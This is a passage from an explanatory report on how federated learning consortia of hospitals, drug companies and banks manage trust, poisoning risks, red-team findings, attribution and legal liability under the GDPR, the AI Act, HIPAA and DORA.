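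At Railway, the October attackers searched the database for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys, which suggests that they wanted something easy to sell. A backdoor in a readmission model has few obvious buyers. This supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that criminals with access to someone's device could earn more by stealing passwords than by poisoning a model.

But a participant may have other reasons to cheat, such as making its own figures look better, and it doesn't have to break into anything. Hospital E could falsify its records through its normal access, so there would be no intrusion to detect or report.

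## How working federations manage trust

A member hospital can falsify its own records without breaking into any system, so the other members depend on the federation's rules about who may join, which code runs, what the server can read and what happens after something goes wrong. Several groups of organisations have published at least part of their arrangements.

### Ten drug companies with secrets to keep

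MELLODDY was a three-year European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022), the companies treat their training data as trade secrets because patents don't yet protect most of them.

Owkin, an AI company, managed the account that combined the updates, so none of the ten drug companies ran the server. Each drug company kept its data in a separate cloud account. The companies shared only the early layers of the model and kept their final layers private, because those layers reflect what each company was testing for.

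Secure aggregation hid the individual updates from Owkin, and an extra mask known only to the drug companies hid the sum. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C held values that added up to 16. If each had also added 20, the server would have seen 76, and only the hospitals would have known to subtract 60. These protections were justified because, in tests, an attacker who could read one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's training data. The project rejected differential privacy because it made the models too inaccurate.

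*IT security of the MELLODDY platform*, by Dieckmann and Göller, describes how the platform's yearly training runs were approved. Before each run, an outside security firm spent two weeks examining the design, reading the code and trying to break in. Engineers then had two weeks to fix the faults, and the firm had one week to retest. Each company consulted its own security team, and training could start only if at least six of the ten companies voted in favour. At least three companies had to review any change made to the code after the audit.

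All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, but the gains were small. The shared models typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% of the gap when estimating how active they were.

Oldenhof and colleagues left poisoning out of their risk analysis. They argue that a company that manipulates its data harms its own results more than anyone else's, so it has no real incentive to cheat as long as it needs a good model. This argument doesn't cover an intruder, who has no use for the model, or a backdoor, which needn't reduce accuracy. A company could also decide to give up a 4% improvement and return to its own model in order to set back nine rivals.

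### Hospitals, banks and a newer drug consortium

The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative (FeTS), led by the University of Pennsylvania, used scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites to train a model to outline glioblastoma, a brain tumour. According to *OpenFL*, which describes the training software, the software was open source, so any member could inspect it. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the shared model's outlines of the tumour core matched experts' outlines 33% better than those of a public model trained on 231 patients.

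That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of federated learning, because the public model was trained on so few patients. Expanding the federation from 2,471 patients to 6,314 did not significantly improve results further on a common test set. The four largest sites also trained their own models, and on average the shared model was not significantly better than those four combined.

Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated fraud detection with 13 banks. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* describes a design in which the company Rhino Health supplies the platform, the banks' data stay encrypted throughout, and the server receives results through secure aggregation. Swift (2025) reports that, in tests on ten million artificial transactions, the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known fraud as a model trained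 on one bank's data. Swift plans to invite more banks before it repeats the tests with real payments.

Five of the nine drug companies in the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, a public model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together, on more than 20,000 confidential structures. Apheris hosts the network, supplies its software and runs the training. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each drug company vetted the software under its own security rules and installed it inside its own systems, which accepted no incoming connections. A company that hadn't finished its approvals had to wait for the next training cycle.

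The share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, the largest improvement any of the drug consortia has claimed. Inc. Russia notes, however, that nobody has peer-reviewed the work and that independent researchers can't freely test the model. Apheris calls its aggregation privacy-preserving without naming the technique, and says it attacks the trained models to confirm they don't leak data.

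In some federations, a member coordinates the others. Fred Hutch is the coordinating centre of the Cancer AI Alliance, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024). It is also one of the four US cancer centres whose data the alliance was using to test eight projects in March 2026 (Fred Hutch, 2026). If a coordinating member also runs the server, hiding individual updates matters more than it would with a neutral operator.

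### What the agreements cover

The published rules are much more detailed about entry and ownership than about misconduct. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* says that contracts separate what each company contributed from what the group produced, that the final parameters belong to the participating members, and that each company decides which computations may use its data. Oldenhof and colleagues mention legal controls but discuss only technical ones in detail. Neither account specifies a penalty for sending false updates or who would pay for retraining.

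Other groups are still writing their rules. The National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* describes a US network that has been working on a member agreement, a transactional agreement and bylaws. FLKit, a guide for health federations, lists liability between partners as a common challenge for legal advisers. The five hospitals would need to settle liability before training, because afterwards a member under suspicion would be helping to negotiate its own penalty.

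### Why a successful pilot says little about attacks

These projects show that competitors will train a model together if they can inspect the system and refuse to take part, and that the shared model can be better than one a member could build alone. They don't show how well the systems resist attack, because none set out to measure what real attackers would do.

MELLODDY tested its privacy protections against several kinds of attack, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The only evidence that it avoided poisoning is that nobody reported any. That evidence is weak, because MELLODDY trained its models in only three yearly runs. If each run had a 30% chance of being attacked (an invented figure), there would be a 34% chance that none of the three was attacked, so three years without a reported attack would rule out little even if the companies could detect every attack.

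Published pilots are also biased towards successful projects, because projects that members abandon over security concerns, as happened with the Swedish readmission project, are less likely to lead to published results.

### Teams paid to break the protections

The UK and US governments paid people to attack federated systems in their privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) prize challenges of 2022 and 2023. "Blue teams" built systems for two tasks, and "red teams" then tried to extract private data from those systems. One task was to detect suspicious payments using synthetic data representing records held by Swift and by banks. The other was to predict who would catch a disease in a simulated population of over seven million.

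The red teams had more access than most real attackers would. Under the UK rules, set out in DrivenData's *Problem Description*, they received the source code, the trained models and every message exchanged between the participants and the server. Judges gave up to 40 points out of 100 for how completely an attack broke a system's privacy claims and up to 30 for how realistic it was. In the US, the attack period lasted two and a half weeks.

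Qi, in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*, summarises what the three winning US red teams tried:

- A team from ETH Zurich went after the flag that banks attach to suspicious accounts. Its attacks revealed the flag with almost perfect accuracy. For the disease task, it showed that the systems it examined predicted no better than more private models that each participant could train alone.
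- Anthony Cardillo, a doctor working alone, traced the logic of the source code to find places where teams had implemented sound cryptography incorrectly.
- Blackbird Labs imitated criminals motivated by profit. It looked for signals in the systems' outputs that would let it work back to the original data.

*The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (Dekoninck and Dimitrov, 2023) reports that the ETH Zurich team significantly compromised every system it evaluated. A non-disclosure agreement covers the details, so the public can't tell which attack worked on which entry. Many of the flaws came from misunderstandings about the task or how the parties would interact. Some systems were relatively secure only because their predictions were close to random.

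The final ranking doesn't show which entries withstood attack either. Rutgers University's Scarlet Pets won the US financial track and Carnegie Mellon University's puffle won the disease track, but the judges also scored accuracy, speed and ease of use.

All of the top US teams used differential privacy, and most added cryptography. The proofs behind those methods cover the protocols as written, so they don't rule out mistakes in the code, which the teams had to get working in about four months. MELLODDY's audits looked for the same kind of mistake.

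The red teams' job was to attack privacy, so the challenges provide no evidence about poisoning. The team that came third in the disease track said that encrypting updates would counter model poisoning. Encryption can stop an outsider from altering an update on its way to the server, but a dishonest participant can encrypt a false one.

### Records that show who did what

Suppose the hospitals' model has been in use for six months when doctors notice that it wrongly predicts "no readmission" for patients with a certain combination of codes. Hospital E may have planted a backdoor, the company may have sent out a faulty program, or an intruder may have altered the model after training. To tell these apart, the hospitals need records that nobody could have rewritten afterwards.

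In every round, each hospital could sign a short statement containing its record count and fingerprints of the model it received, the training program it ran and the update it sent. If each log entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, changing an old entry breaks every later link. MELLODDY kept a ledger of this general kind on a private blockchain, with copies distributed among the drug companies, according to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*.

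Investigators can use such a log to clear people as well as implicate them. If hospital E's entry shows the same program fingerprint as everyone else's, the company didn't send it a special version. If the fingerprint of the finished model differs from that of the model in use, someone changed the model after training. But a signature shows only which key was used, and an intruder on hospital E's network could have used the hospital's key.

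Tests before release reduce the number of cases that need investigating. FeTS held back a fifth of each site's patients for testing and kept six whole sites out of training. MELLODDY also held back data at first, but then retrained its final models on all of it. Oldenhof and colleagues acknowledge that this left no data for evaluating the final models, and assume that these models were better than the versions the companies had tested. A company that behaved honestly until the retraining could therefore have poisoned the final models without facing a test on held-back data.

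FeTS researchers also traced a fault to one member, Site 48, which had labelled some of its scans wrongly. They noticed faults during training if these were large enough to lower the shared model's overall score, but found subtler ones, including Site 48's, only afterwards, by looking for sites where the model scored unusually badly. Site 48's scores differed from the federation's average by far more than chance could explain (*p* < 3 × 10⁻¹²). The shared model seemed unharmed, since one site's errors were heavily diluted among 71 sites. The same check might miss a deliberate attacker, who could label its test records correctly and falsify only its training records.

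### Scoring each participant's past influence

If the server has stored every update, an investigator can estimate how much each hospital contributed to a particular wrong answer. Let *x* be the patient's record and *ŷ* the wrong prediction. The loss ℓ(*w*; *x*, *ŷ*) treats the wrong prediction as if it were correct, so it falls as the model moves towards the error. Participant *k*'s score adds up how much its weighted updates lowered that loss:

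$$s_k=-\sum_t \frac{n_k}{n}\,\nabla\ell(w_t;x,\hat y)\cdot\Delta_k^t$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the gradient in one round is (−0.5, 0.2). Hospital A's weighted update is (0.02, 0.01), which lowers the loss by 0.008, so A's score is 0.008. Hospital E's update is (0.10, −0.05), which gives it a score of 0.06. Hospital B's update is (−0.01, 0.03), which raises the loss by 0.011, so B's score is −0.011.

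A high score justifies checking a hospital's records but doesn't prove guilt. An honest hospital that treats most of the patients with that combination of codes could have the highest score because its records contribute the most to what the model learns about them. The formula is also an approximation that works best when each round changes the model only slightly. Tracing can't begin until someone notices a wrong answer, which rarely happens with a well-hidden backdoor.

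### Removing one member's influence

The quickest remedy is to roll back to a model saved before the harm began. This discards everyone's later work, and it fails if the dishonest hospital has taken part since the first round.

Retraining without that hospital is more reliable but expensive. In its third year, MELLODDY spent $1.189 million on computing for 219 training and evaluation jobs, or about $5,400 each. A typical job made around 20 passes through the data, each taking 1.7 to 12.9 hours, so repeating one would take from a day and a half to eleven days. The AISB Network's first model took almost a month to train on 80 high-end GPUs, and to retrain it, members would also have to find another month when all of their machines were free.

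One shortcut is to delete hospital E's updates from the log and average the rest. Suppose one parameter starts at 0, all five hospitals have equal weight, and in each round every hospital moves the parameter halfway from its current value towards the one that suits that hospital's data. That value is 0.5 for A to D, while E pulls towards 1.5.

| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training with E | 0.35 | 0.525 |
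| Stored updates from A to D only | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Full retraining without E | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Deleting E's updates gives 0.325 instead of the correct 0.375, because the other hospitals' updates still reflect E's influence. E had already raised the model's value by the second round, so A to D sent smaller updates than they would have without E. A compromise is to use the stored updates for most rounds and occasionally ask the remaining hospitals for fresh ones. If they recomputed every tenth round of a 1,000-round run, they would train for 100 rounds instead of 1,000, though the result would still only approximate full retraining.

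Removing a member can also expose its data. Oldenhof and colleagues warn that if one company leaves, an attacker can compare the shared model's updates before and after and attribute the difference to that company. They suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups, but a federation that followed this rule strictly couldn't expel one cheating member on its own.

### Keeping updates secret and still being able to open them

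Both tracing and the recovery methods that require less computation need each participant's individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Storing readable copies would undo much of that protection. It would also be riskier than letting the server read the updates briefly, because a single break-in could expose those from every round. In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK's data protection regulator includes individual updates among the risks to assess.

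Disk space is a minor problem by comparison. In Apheris's example federation, five companies each send about 2 GB per round, so keeping 500 rounds would take about 5 TB.

| Option | Who can open an update | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow: an outside firm holds the updates | The firm | Fees, and a single place where a thief or a dishonest employee could get everything |
| Attested log: a program in protected hardware stores the updates and releases only influence scores | Nobody, if the hardware holds | Suitable hardware, and the risk that someone breaks it while the log exists |
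| Disclosure on a vote | An agreed number of members together | Members who collude can read an innocent rival's update, and allies of a guilty one can refuse |
| Self-scoring: each member calculates its own influence | Nobody | Cryptographic proofs that every member did the calculation honestly |

Oldenhof and colleagues raise the last option for a related problem, measuring each company's contribution when secure aggregation hides it. They caution that companies could report false scores unless others can verify the calculation.

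A federation can easily extend the simplest kind of secure aggregation to let members vote to disclose a participant's value. In the earlier example, hospital C held the value 5, subtracted the masks 8 and 6 that it shared with A and B, and sent −9. If the server keeps C's signed message and A and B later reveal their masks, anyone can add 8 and 6 to −9 to recover the 5 without C's cooperation. A could frame C by revealing a false mask, so each pair should sign a fingerprint of its shared seed before training begins.

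This method needs every other member to agree, so one ally of the guilty hospital can block it. The hospitals could lower the threshold by having each member encrypt a copy of its update and split the key into shares, any three of which would unlock the copy. Each hospital would have to prove that the encrypted copy matched the update it had masked, or a cheat could submit a harmless copy instead. A threshold like MELLODDY's six votes out of ten would let any six drug companies read a competitor's update, which the other four might never accept.

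If five hospitals reveal a member's update only when the other four all agree, they give up almost no privacy within the group, because four colluding members can already work out the fifth's update by subtracting their own from the total. The hospitals would still have to decide how long to keep the messages and masks. If they delete them after a year, they can't use them to trace a backdoor discovered in the second year.

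## What laws and regulators say about responsibility

The law partly determines how long the five hospitals may keep old messages and masks. If the hospitals are in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any messages that contain personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The hospitals need a lawful reason to keep these messages and must delete them when that reason no longer applies. The GDPR also determines who must answer to patients and regulators when something goes wrong.

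### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A party's role depends more on what it does than on what the contract calls it. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller.

Each hospital is a controller when it trains on its own patients' records. Five hospitals that together choose the purpose, the model and the fields to include are probably joint controllers of the shared training. They must agree on who handles each duty, but a patient can exercise their rights against any of the hospitals.

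A hospital can be a joint controller even if it never sees the other hospitals' records. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, even though the operator received only anonymous statistics about visitors. A year later, in a case about Facebook's "Like" button, the court limited a website's responsibility to collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. By the same reasoning, hospital A would share responsibility for the joint training but not for how hospital E secures its own records.

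The company is a processor if it only combines updates as the hospitals instruct. If it also uses the updates to improve a product for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use. The cloud provider is a sub-processor because it works for the company. The company needs the hospitals' permission to hire the provider and is liable to them if the provider fails in its data protection duties.

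The company and the cloud provider have these duties only if the updates they handle are personal data.

### Whether an update is personal data

The European Union's TechDispatch advises against assuming that updates are anonymous. It recommends that controllers ask, before a project starts, whether anyone could use what the participants exchange to extract information about a person in the training data. Staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, and of AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, wrote the paper, which does not set out EDPS policy. They expect that reconstruction will often be impossible.

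*Opinion 28/2024* of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats a finished model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them by querying it, is insignificant. The assessment must cover every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The TechDispatch calls for a similar assessment of the local models that participants exchange during training.

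The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends a "motivated intruder" test in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's series on federated learning. The test considers how a determined person might use the means available to each party to identify someone. The ICO says an organisation that finds a risk should combine federated learning with other protections. It also warns that adding noise does not automatically make a model's output anonymous.

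Pseudonymised data may be personal data for one party but not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of the comments to the auditors Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not link them to the people who wrote them without extra information. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, and may not be for a recipient that can't identify the people concerned.

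However, the court assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's perspective when the SRB collected the comments. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Forsgren and Brännvall of the Swedish research institute RISE write in *LeakPro* (2026) that organisations must assess identifiability from the receiver's perspective. That test may settle the receiver's duties, but not what the hospitals must tell their patients.

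The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way. Nobody has yet applied the ruling to federated learning in a decision that binds the hospitals. The table shows how the ruling's reasoning might apply to them.

| Who holds the information | What it could use to identify a patient | Likely status |
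|---|---|---|
| The hospital that computed the update | The original records | Safest to treat as personal data |
| The company, if it reads each update | Gradient inversion, with knowledge of the training program | Depends on the model and the batch size |
| The company, if secure aggregation works | The sum of all the updates | A stronger case that it is not personal data |
| Another hospital | The shared model and its own records | Possibly personal data |
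| The cloud provider | Whatever it can read in the server's memory | The same as for the company, unless the hardware encrypts the memory |

*A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) still treats the status of combined results and the identity of the controller as open questions. Its experiments on four public datasets suggest that combining secure aggregation with differential privacy balances privacy and usefulness better.

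In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of the court's approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The changes to EU AI law that took effect in July 2026 are separate and did not change that definition. Until the proposal becomes law, the existing definition applies as the court interprets it.

### The Swedish readmission pilot

Sweden's data protection regulator, IMY, has examined a project very similar to that of the five hospitals. Two public healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with support from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) is IMY's report on the project, which it chose for its first regulatory sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator advises innovative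 projects without exempting them from the law.

About 15 people took part in the pilot, which ran workshops from September to December 2022. The providers agreed on a model and on fields such as sex, age and length of stay. They set up federated training through a central server and tested it without real patient data.

IMY first concluded that it appeared lawful for each provider to train on its own patients' records. Swedish law allows care providers to use patient data to improve the quality of care. Lawmakers explaining this rule in the 1990s had in mind activities like monitoring incidents, but IMY favoured an interpretation that keeps up with technology, after consulting the National Board of Health and Welfare.

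The second question was whether the providers would disclose patient data to each other. The providers had described two possible attacks, both of which need only the finished shared model and the attacker's own training data:

- In membership inference, the attacker compares the model's predictions for its own patients with those for invented ones. It trains a second model to recognise records that were in the training data. With only two providers, any such record that isn't the attacker's own must belong to the other.
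- In model inversion, the attacker starts with a random record and adjusts it until the shared model predicts readmission with near certainty. It then infers that a record like this was probably in the training data.

The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, deliberate effort and a couple of weeks' work, and might still fail. According to IMY's English summary, it would be "possible, albeit cumbersome" for one provider to obtain the other's personal data. IMY therefore concluded that the providers could be considered to disclose patient data to each other, but said this might not apply to other forms of federated learning.

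IMY's report gives no success rate for either attack, so its conclusion rests only on what was possible. The second attack also looks weak as described, because a model may predict near-certain readmission for any very ill patient, even one whose data it wasn't trained on.

Finally, IMY considered whether the law allowed such a disclosure. Swedish public authorities must generally give each other information on request unless it is secret, and patient data is usually secret. IMY didn't assess whether an exception to secrecy might apply. It also left open who was the controller for the central server and whether one provider could lawfully process data from the other. The providers therefore never got a final answer on whether their federation was legal.

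Valadi and colleagues write that the project was not extended as a result. They identify the threat as gradient inversion, but IMY's report describes attacks on the finished model. Secure aggregation would not stop a participant from attacking that model. IMY suggested exploring differential privacy, simpler models and less overtraining, but did not examine any of these. Brännvall, Linge and Östman responded in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning* with experiments on differential privacy and on computing with encrypted data.

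Later accounts made IMY's conclusion sound broader than it was. AI Sweden's *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data* (2025) says that models trained on personal data must be considered personal data, because IMY had found it impossible to assess the probability of a leak. In AI Sweden's *When will an AI model reveal your sensitive data?* (2024), project manager Johan Östman says, more accurately, that a model is personal data "at least sometimes".

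Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish regulatory attitude has since become more favourable. Regulators increasingly present federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided the risks have been properly assessed. IMY joined the legal reference group for LeakPro, a project that built a tool to measure how much a model leaks. Both healthcare providers were partners in the project. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, reports in *LEAKPRO* that another partner has used the tool with IMY. According to AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026), the follow-up project aims to connect its results to the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data. IMY and E-hälsomyndigheten, the Swedish eHealth agency, have also called for more legal guidance on health data.

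IMY has become more willing to help, but it has not relaxed its reading of the law. *Vidarebehandling av personuppgifter i vårdnadsärenden för att träna en AI-modell* (2025) examines a plan to train a model on records from child custody cases. IMY thought the training probably did not count as a statistical purpose, for which the GDPR makes it easier to reuse data.

### Who the provider is under the AI Act

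The EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into use under their own name. The Act generally doesn't cover research and development before that point, so a group of hospitals could train an experimental model together without anyone becoming a provider.

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider doesn't fit federated learning well, because the server controls the model and the participants control the data. Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, argue that the server's operator should be the only provider. They accept that participants could also meet the definition, but the Act regulates the design of a whole system and has no equivalent of the GDPR's joint controllers.

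The paper cites the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The final Act still has no category for joint providers, but its definition of a provider also depends on whose name is on the system. If the company sells the readmission model under its own brand, the company is the provider. If the hospitals pay the company to build the model and then put it into use under their own names, the hospitals may be providers, because they had it developed.

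Making the company the provider is also a problem, because the provider of a high-risk system must check the quality of its training data, which the company can't see. It would have to give the hospitals detailed rules for preparing records and training on them. Woisetschläger and colleagues warn that giving such rules might make the company a controller under the GDPR and reduce the hospitals to processors.

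That outcome seems unlikely for patient records. The hospitals collected them to provide care, and each decides whether to use them for training. Sweden's Patient Data Act makes a care provider the controller of any personal data processing it carries out. A company that set strict rules would more plausibly become a joint controller with the hospitals.

Woisetschläger and colleagues recommend binding terms that require participants to report what the provider needs to know. When the participants are phones, they think the server's operator must take all the responsibility. Hospitals could take some of it, because they already keep careful records and have compliance staff.

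### Duties on poisoning and leaks

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

A provider would have a weak argument that Article 15 doesn't cover a hospital that sends a false update in federated learning. It could point out that the Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pretrained components, whereas *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses the term for malicious updates from participants. It could add that the hospital is an authorised member of the federation, not an unauthorised third party. But the Act's list of attacks is not exhaustive, and it includes data poisoning, which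 would cover falsified hospital records.

The Act doesn't prescribe a particular defence. The TechDispatch says that detecting outliers can usually mitigate data poisoning, but in simulations this often fails when participants' data differ. A provider that relied only on an outlier filter would struggle to show that it had taken the risk seriously.

Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Act's introductory text mentions model training among the purposes of such supplies. If the company is the provider, the rule probably covers its cloud contract and arguably the hospitals' updates. The hospitals could use this agreement to settle questions that the published consortium agreements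 leave unclear: who keeps signed logs, who investigates a suspicious update and who pays for retraining.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety certification. It would probably cover the readmission model if the model counted as a medical device that required outside certification.

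### What cloud contracts and banking rules add

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it is responsible for "security of the cloud" and its customers are responsible for "security in the cloud". AWS would therefore have to fix a flaw in the software that separates its customers from one another, while a customer would have to fix a weak password on its own server. The division is less clear when the customer must install a patch or choose a setting such as error-correcting memory.

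A cloud provider that is responsible for a fault may not have to pay for all the harm it causes. AWS's standard customer agreement generally limits AWS's liability to what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous 12 months. If the company paid €60,000 in that time and a breach cost the five hospitals €150,000 each, the company could recover at most €60,000 of the €750,000 total loss from the provider under such a limit. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

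Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations even when it uses an outside technology supplier. The bank's contracts must specify where the supplier keeps data and require the supplier to help after an incident. For critical or important functions, the bank also needs audit rights and a plan for moving to another supplier.

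Financial supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025, they designated 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DORA doesn't abolish liability limits. It doesn't apply to hospitals either, but they could ask for the same contract terms. A fraud-detection federation of EU banks would need to check whether the company running its server counts as a technology supplier under DORA.

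### The United States and the United Kingdom

US hospitals follow HIPAA, the federal law on health information. An organisation that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital is a business associate and must sign an agreement with the hospital. The US health department's cloud computing guidance applies this rule even to a provider that stores encrypted records without the key. This is stricter than the approach of the EU's Court of Justice, where it can matter whether the recipient is able to identify people.

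HIPAA has no specific rule for model updates. A hospital can treat information as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier or if an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing names and dates from the records doesn't address what a model update might reveal, so an expert's assessment seems more suitable.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and covers poisoning and reconstruction in federated learning. It creates no legal duty, but someone suing a developer could cite it as evidence that the developer should have known about these attacks.

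UK law keeps the GDPR's controller and processor roles. It has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a UK federation would rely mainly on data protection law, medical device rules, contracts and negligence law.

### A member's backdoor harms a patient

Suppose that hospital E plants a backdoor in the shared model in 2027. Hospital A then uses the model to decide which patients need a follow-up call. The model wrongly predicts "no readmission" for a patient with a certain combination of codes, nobody calls, and the patient suffers serious harm.

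The patient's most direct claim is against hospital A. The hospital still has a duty to provide competent care when it uses a model, although the rules on negligence and compensation vary between countries. Hospital A might respond that it had tested the model properly and could not have found the trigger.

The patient may also have a claim for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Under it, the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the patient because someone else contributed to the harm. If the company supplied the model, it would have to compensate the patient for a defect even though hospital E had planted it.

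If the hospitals developed the model for their own use, the manufacturer is harder to identify. A court might decide that it was the consortium, every hospital or only the hospital that used the model. The court would also have to decide whether hospital E supplied a defective component by sending a poisoned update.

The manufacturer could argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is available in some EU countries, and it has some force because nobody can search for every possible trigger. But researchers have described backdoors in federated learning since 2018, so the manufacturer should have known about the general risk.

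The AI Act would help the patient less. If the model were a medical device that needed outside certification, the provider's high-risk duties wouldn't apply until August 2028. Even then, the Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, and it doesn't give patients a right to compensation. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

Whoever pays the patient would want to recover the money from hospital E. Deliberately falsifying an update would almost certainly breach any reasonable member agreement, but the claim depends on proving who did it. Signed logs might link the update to hospital E's key without showing whether an employee or an intruder used it. An agreement could make each member responsible for updates signed with its key, unless it can prove it took agreed precautions. Without such a term, the other members may be unable to recover their money,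 even if they strongly suspect who falsified the update.

### A cloud flaw exposes every hospital's updates

In the second case, a flaw in the cloud provider's isolation lets another customer copy all five hospitals' updates from the company's server. If the updates are personal data, the GDPR requires the cloud provider to tell the company without undue delay, and the company to tell the hospitals. The hospitals then have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify their regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They must also tell patients if the risk to them is high.

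Whether the updates are personal data is much less certain. That depends partly on what the attacker could reconstruct, which varies with the type of data, the size of the batches and whether secure aggregation masked the updates. The hospitals would need to assess this within days, so before training begins they should test how much their updates leak. If they're unsure, notifying the regulator is safer than relying on an untested claim that the updates are anonymous.

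A patient could seek compensation from the hospitals, the company or the cloud provider. Under the GDPR, a controller is liable for harm caused by processing that breaches the regulation. A processor is liable only if it failed in its own duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If several parties are responsible for the same harm, each is liable to the patient for all of it, and a party that pays in full can recover the others' shares.

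In 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller must prove that its security was appropriate, and a person's well-founded fear that someone will misuse their data can count as harm.

A cloud provider that had left a known flaw unpatched for a year would therefore have difficulty defending itself. If the flaw was previously unknown and the provider fixed it promptly, the patient's claim might fail. The hospitals could still face questions about why they let the company store readable updates or rent a machine where only a container separated customers.

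The liability limit in the cloud contract binds the company that signed it, but it doesn't limit a patient's claim under the GDPR. The company also can't use that limit against the hospitals unless its contract with them contains a similar one. With the earlier figures, the company could owe the hospitals as much as €750,000 and recover only €60,000 from the cloud provider. A small company might go bankrupt before paying, so the hospitals should check its insurance as well as its security.
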